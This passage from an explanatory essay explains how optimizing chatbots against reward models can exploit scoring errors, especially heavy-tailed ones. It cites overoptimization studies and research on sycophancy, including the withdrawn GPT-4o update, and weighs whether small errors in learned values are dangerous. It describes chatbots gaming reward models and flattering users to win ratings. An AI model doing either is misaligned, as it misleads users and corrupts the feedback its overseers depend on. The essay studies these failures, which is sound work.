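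That changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not nearly as rare as on a bell curve. Suppose one error in ten is above 3, one in 100 above 30, and one in 1,000 above 300, roughly as in a Cauchy distribution. Among 1,000 answers, the winner will usually have an error in the hundreds, while even the best true value is only about 3. The search therefore finds the answer with the biggest error, whose true value is about 0 on average. A search through ten answers does a little better, so with errors like these, more searching eventually makes the result worse.

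When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually requires both a good answer and a lucky error, because neither is likely to raise the score enough alone. When errors are heavy-tailed, one huge error is enough to produce a very high score.

The penalty for moving away from the original chatbot may not prevent this. Suppose the original chatbot would produce a certain worthless output once in a billion answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A chatbot that produces it once in 1,000 answers gains 10 points on average. Its distance from the original is about 0.013, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is less than 0.001. Developers can prevent an error of this size by capping scores, but a cap doesn't help the reward model tell good answers from bad ones that also score at the cap.

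Errors can also be worse than random. If false claims make an answer more convincing, the answers with the largest errors tend to have less value than average.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, since it could score any number of answers, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimized a chatbot against a smaller model, that model's scores for the chatbot's answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. The experiment compared two reward models, so the gap between a reward model and people could be larger or smaller.

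Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on questions with checkable answers, mostly in math, science and programming. With their own reward model, doubling the number of candidates helped less each time:

| Number of candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result (%) | 51.2 | 54.3 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 |

Some of the other reward models stopped improving or got worse when they had many candidates to choose from. Wang and colleagues also tried preferring answers whose predicted scores varied less, which helped by less than 0.2 points at every number of candidates.

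A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how well it works when a chatbot is optimized against it. In Malik and colleagues' tests of 113 reward models, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers. But in reinforcement learning, reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 percent produced chatbots of similar quality, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the chatbot. The older test that *RewardBench 2* replaced had a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of that time, those with higher scores on the older test tended to produce worse chatbots.

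### When raters reward flattery

Some of the errors come from the raters. People often give high ratings to sycophantic answers, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported a user's mistaken belief over a correct answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger language models were more sycophantic than smaller ones.

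Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the chatbot more.

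In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users too much. The company later said that one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose that adding a compliment to one of two equally good answers makes 60 percent of raters pick it. The reward model will then score an answer about 0.4 points higher if it includes a compliment, and a chatbot trained on those scores can gain the extra points by adding a compliment to almost any answer. Hiring ten times as many raters would only make the 0.4-point estimate more precise.

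When a chatbot flatters the person rating its answer, the rating does not meet conditions C of the response schema. Developers could ask someone else to rate the answer, such as the other party to the conflict. This should remove much of the effect of compliments, but developers would again face the problem of choosing suitable judges. A chatbot that can change what users believe causes a more lasting problem, because later ratings may come from people it has already influenced.

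### Color and values on the same five features

Values do worse than color on all five features that seemed to explain why machines learned color more easily than smell or humor:

| | Color | Values, as people express them in ratings and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying dimensions | Three | Unknown: Wang and colleagues trained one model on 19 attributes, while Ashkinaze and colleagues chose 11 values |
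| Agreement among people | High for clear cases | Complete for 87 percent of harmlessness examples, but 46 percent of overall preference examples had raters on both sides |
| Stability of conditions | Researchers can measure and control the lighting | Flattery raises ratings, and no instrument measures it |
| Background knowledge | Little for naming a plain patch | A lot: judging whether to kill a bear requires knowing what bears do to children |
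| Independent check on errors | A meter and the CIE's table | Raters can check an answer's facts, but not its value |

The number of dimensions matters even more when a system searches for high scores. A screen with 256 levels each of red, green and blue can show about 16.8 million colors. A computer can run a color classifier on all of them and chart the results, so somebody will notice if the classifier gives its highest score for "red" to a green.

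Nobody can do this for text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences of 200 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and most are unlike anything the raters saw, but a reward model gives each one a score. Reinforcement learning reaches only a tiny fraction of them, but it moves toward the ones with high scores.

### Whether small errors matter

Grace's argument from faces suggests that a machine can closely learn a concept from examples even when nobody can define it. Evidence from reward models partly supports her, since they often predict human judgments about as accurately as the level of agreement among people allows. People still disagree about whether the remaining errors are dangerous.

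Those who worry less add that a system doesn't have to search for the highest possible score. It could act more like an assistant who follows requests, asks when it is unsure and accepts correction. They also argue that friends don't share exactly the same values, yet making one of them much more capable wouldn't obviously lead to disaster.

Those who worry more usually reply to Grace that the outcomes a network treats as close may differ from the ones a person would. Wynn and colleagues' robot is a mild example, since it may not treat two thefts as alike. Image networks are a stranger example. When researchers search for the picture that most strongly activates part of a network, without requiring it to look natural, they often get something like static, even though the network may be excellent at recognizing ordinary photographs.

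This example proves that a network's concept of a perfect cat can differ greatly from ours, but it does not prove that every search will find the difference. The researchers could adjust each pixel freely, while a chatbot that stays close to its original behavior mostly produces ordinary sentences. An AI system that controls a robot or runs a company can bring about many more kinds of outcomes than one that only writes, so it has more chances to find cases where its values differ from ours. Some people who accept this think the extra risk is small, because most of what matters about human values can be put into words.

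Another reason to worry is that values may be harder to learn than ordinary objects. Learning about trees helps a machine predict how the world will look, because trees exist and behave in regular ways. But a machine might predict rocks and weather well without any concept of what is good. This worry applies less to language models, which learn from human writing, because predicting what people write requires learning what they praise and condemn.

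Much of the dispute depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow something like a bell curve, a machine that searches hard will waste part of its effort but still find good outcomes, as in the table with 1,000 answers. If they are heavy-tailed, searching hard can cancel the benefit of everything the machine learned. Ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish these cases well, because the worst errors are too rare to appear in them. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one answer in a million is disastrously overrated, people would have to check about three million random answers and find no such error. That check still wouldn't show how often the answers chosen by a search are disastrously overrated.

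The disagreement is partly about how much proof to demand. An engineer building the world's longest bridge wouldn't trust the design just because shorter bridges built to it have stood. She would want a detailed model of the new bridge, and nobody has such a model for learned values. People who would accept less proof answer that a method can make a good outcome much more likely without guaranteeing it.

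Developers can also correct errors as they find them, by asking people to rate the answers a search has found and retraining the reward model on those ratings. This works for answers that look like static or gibberish, because any rater will reject them. It works less well for flattery, because the same raters may give it high marks again.
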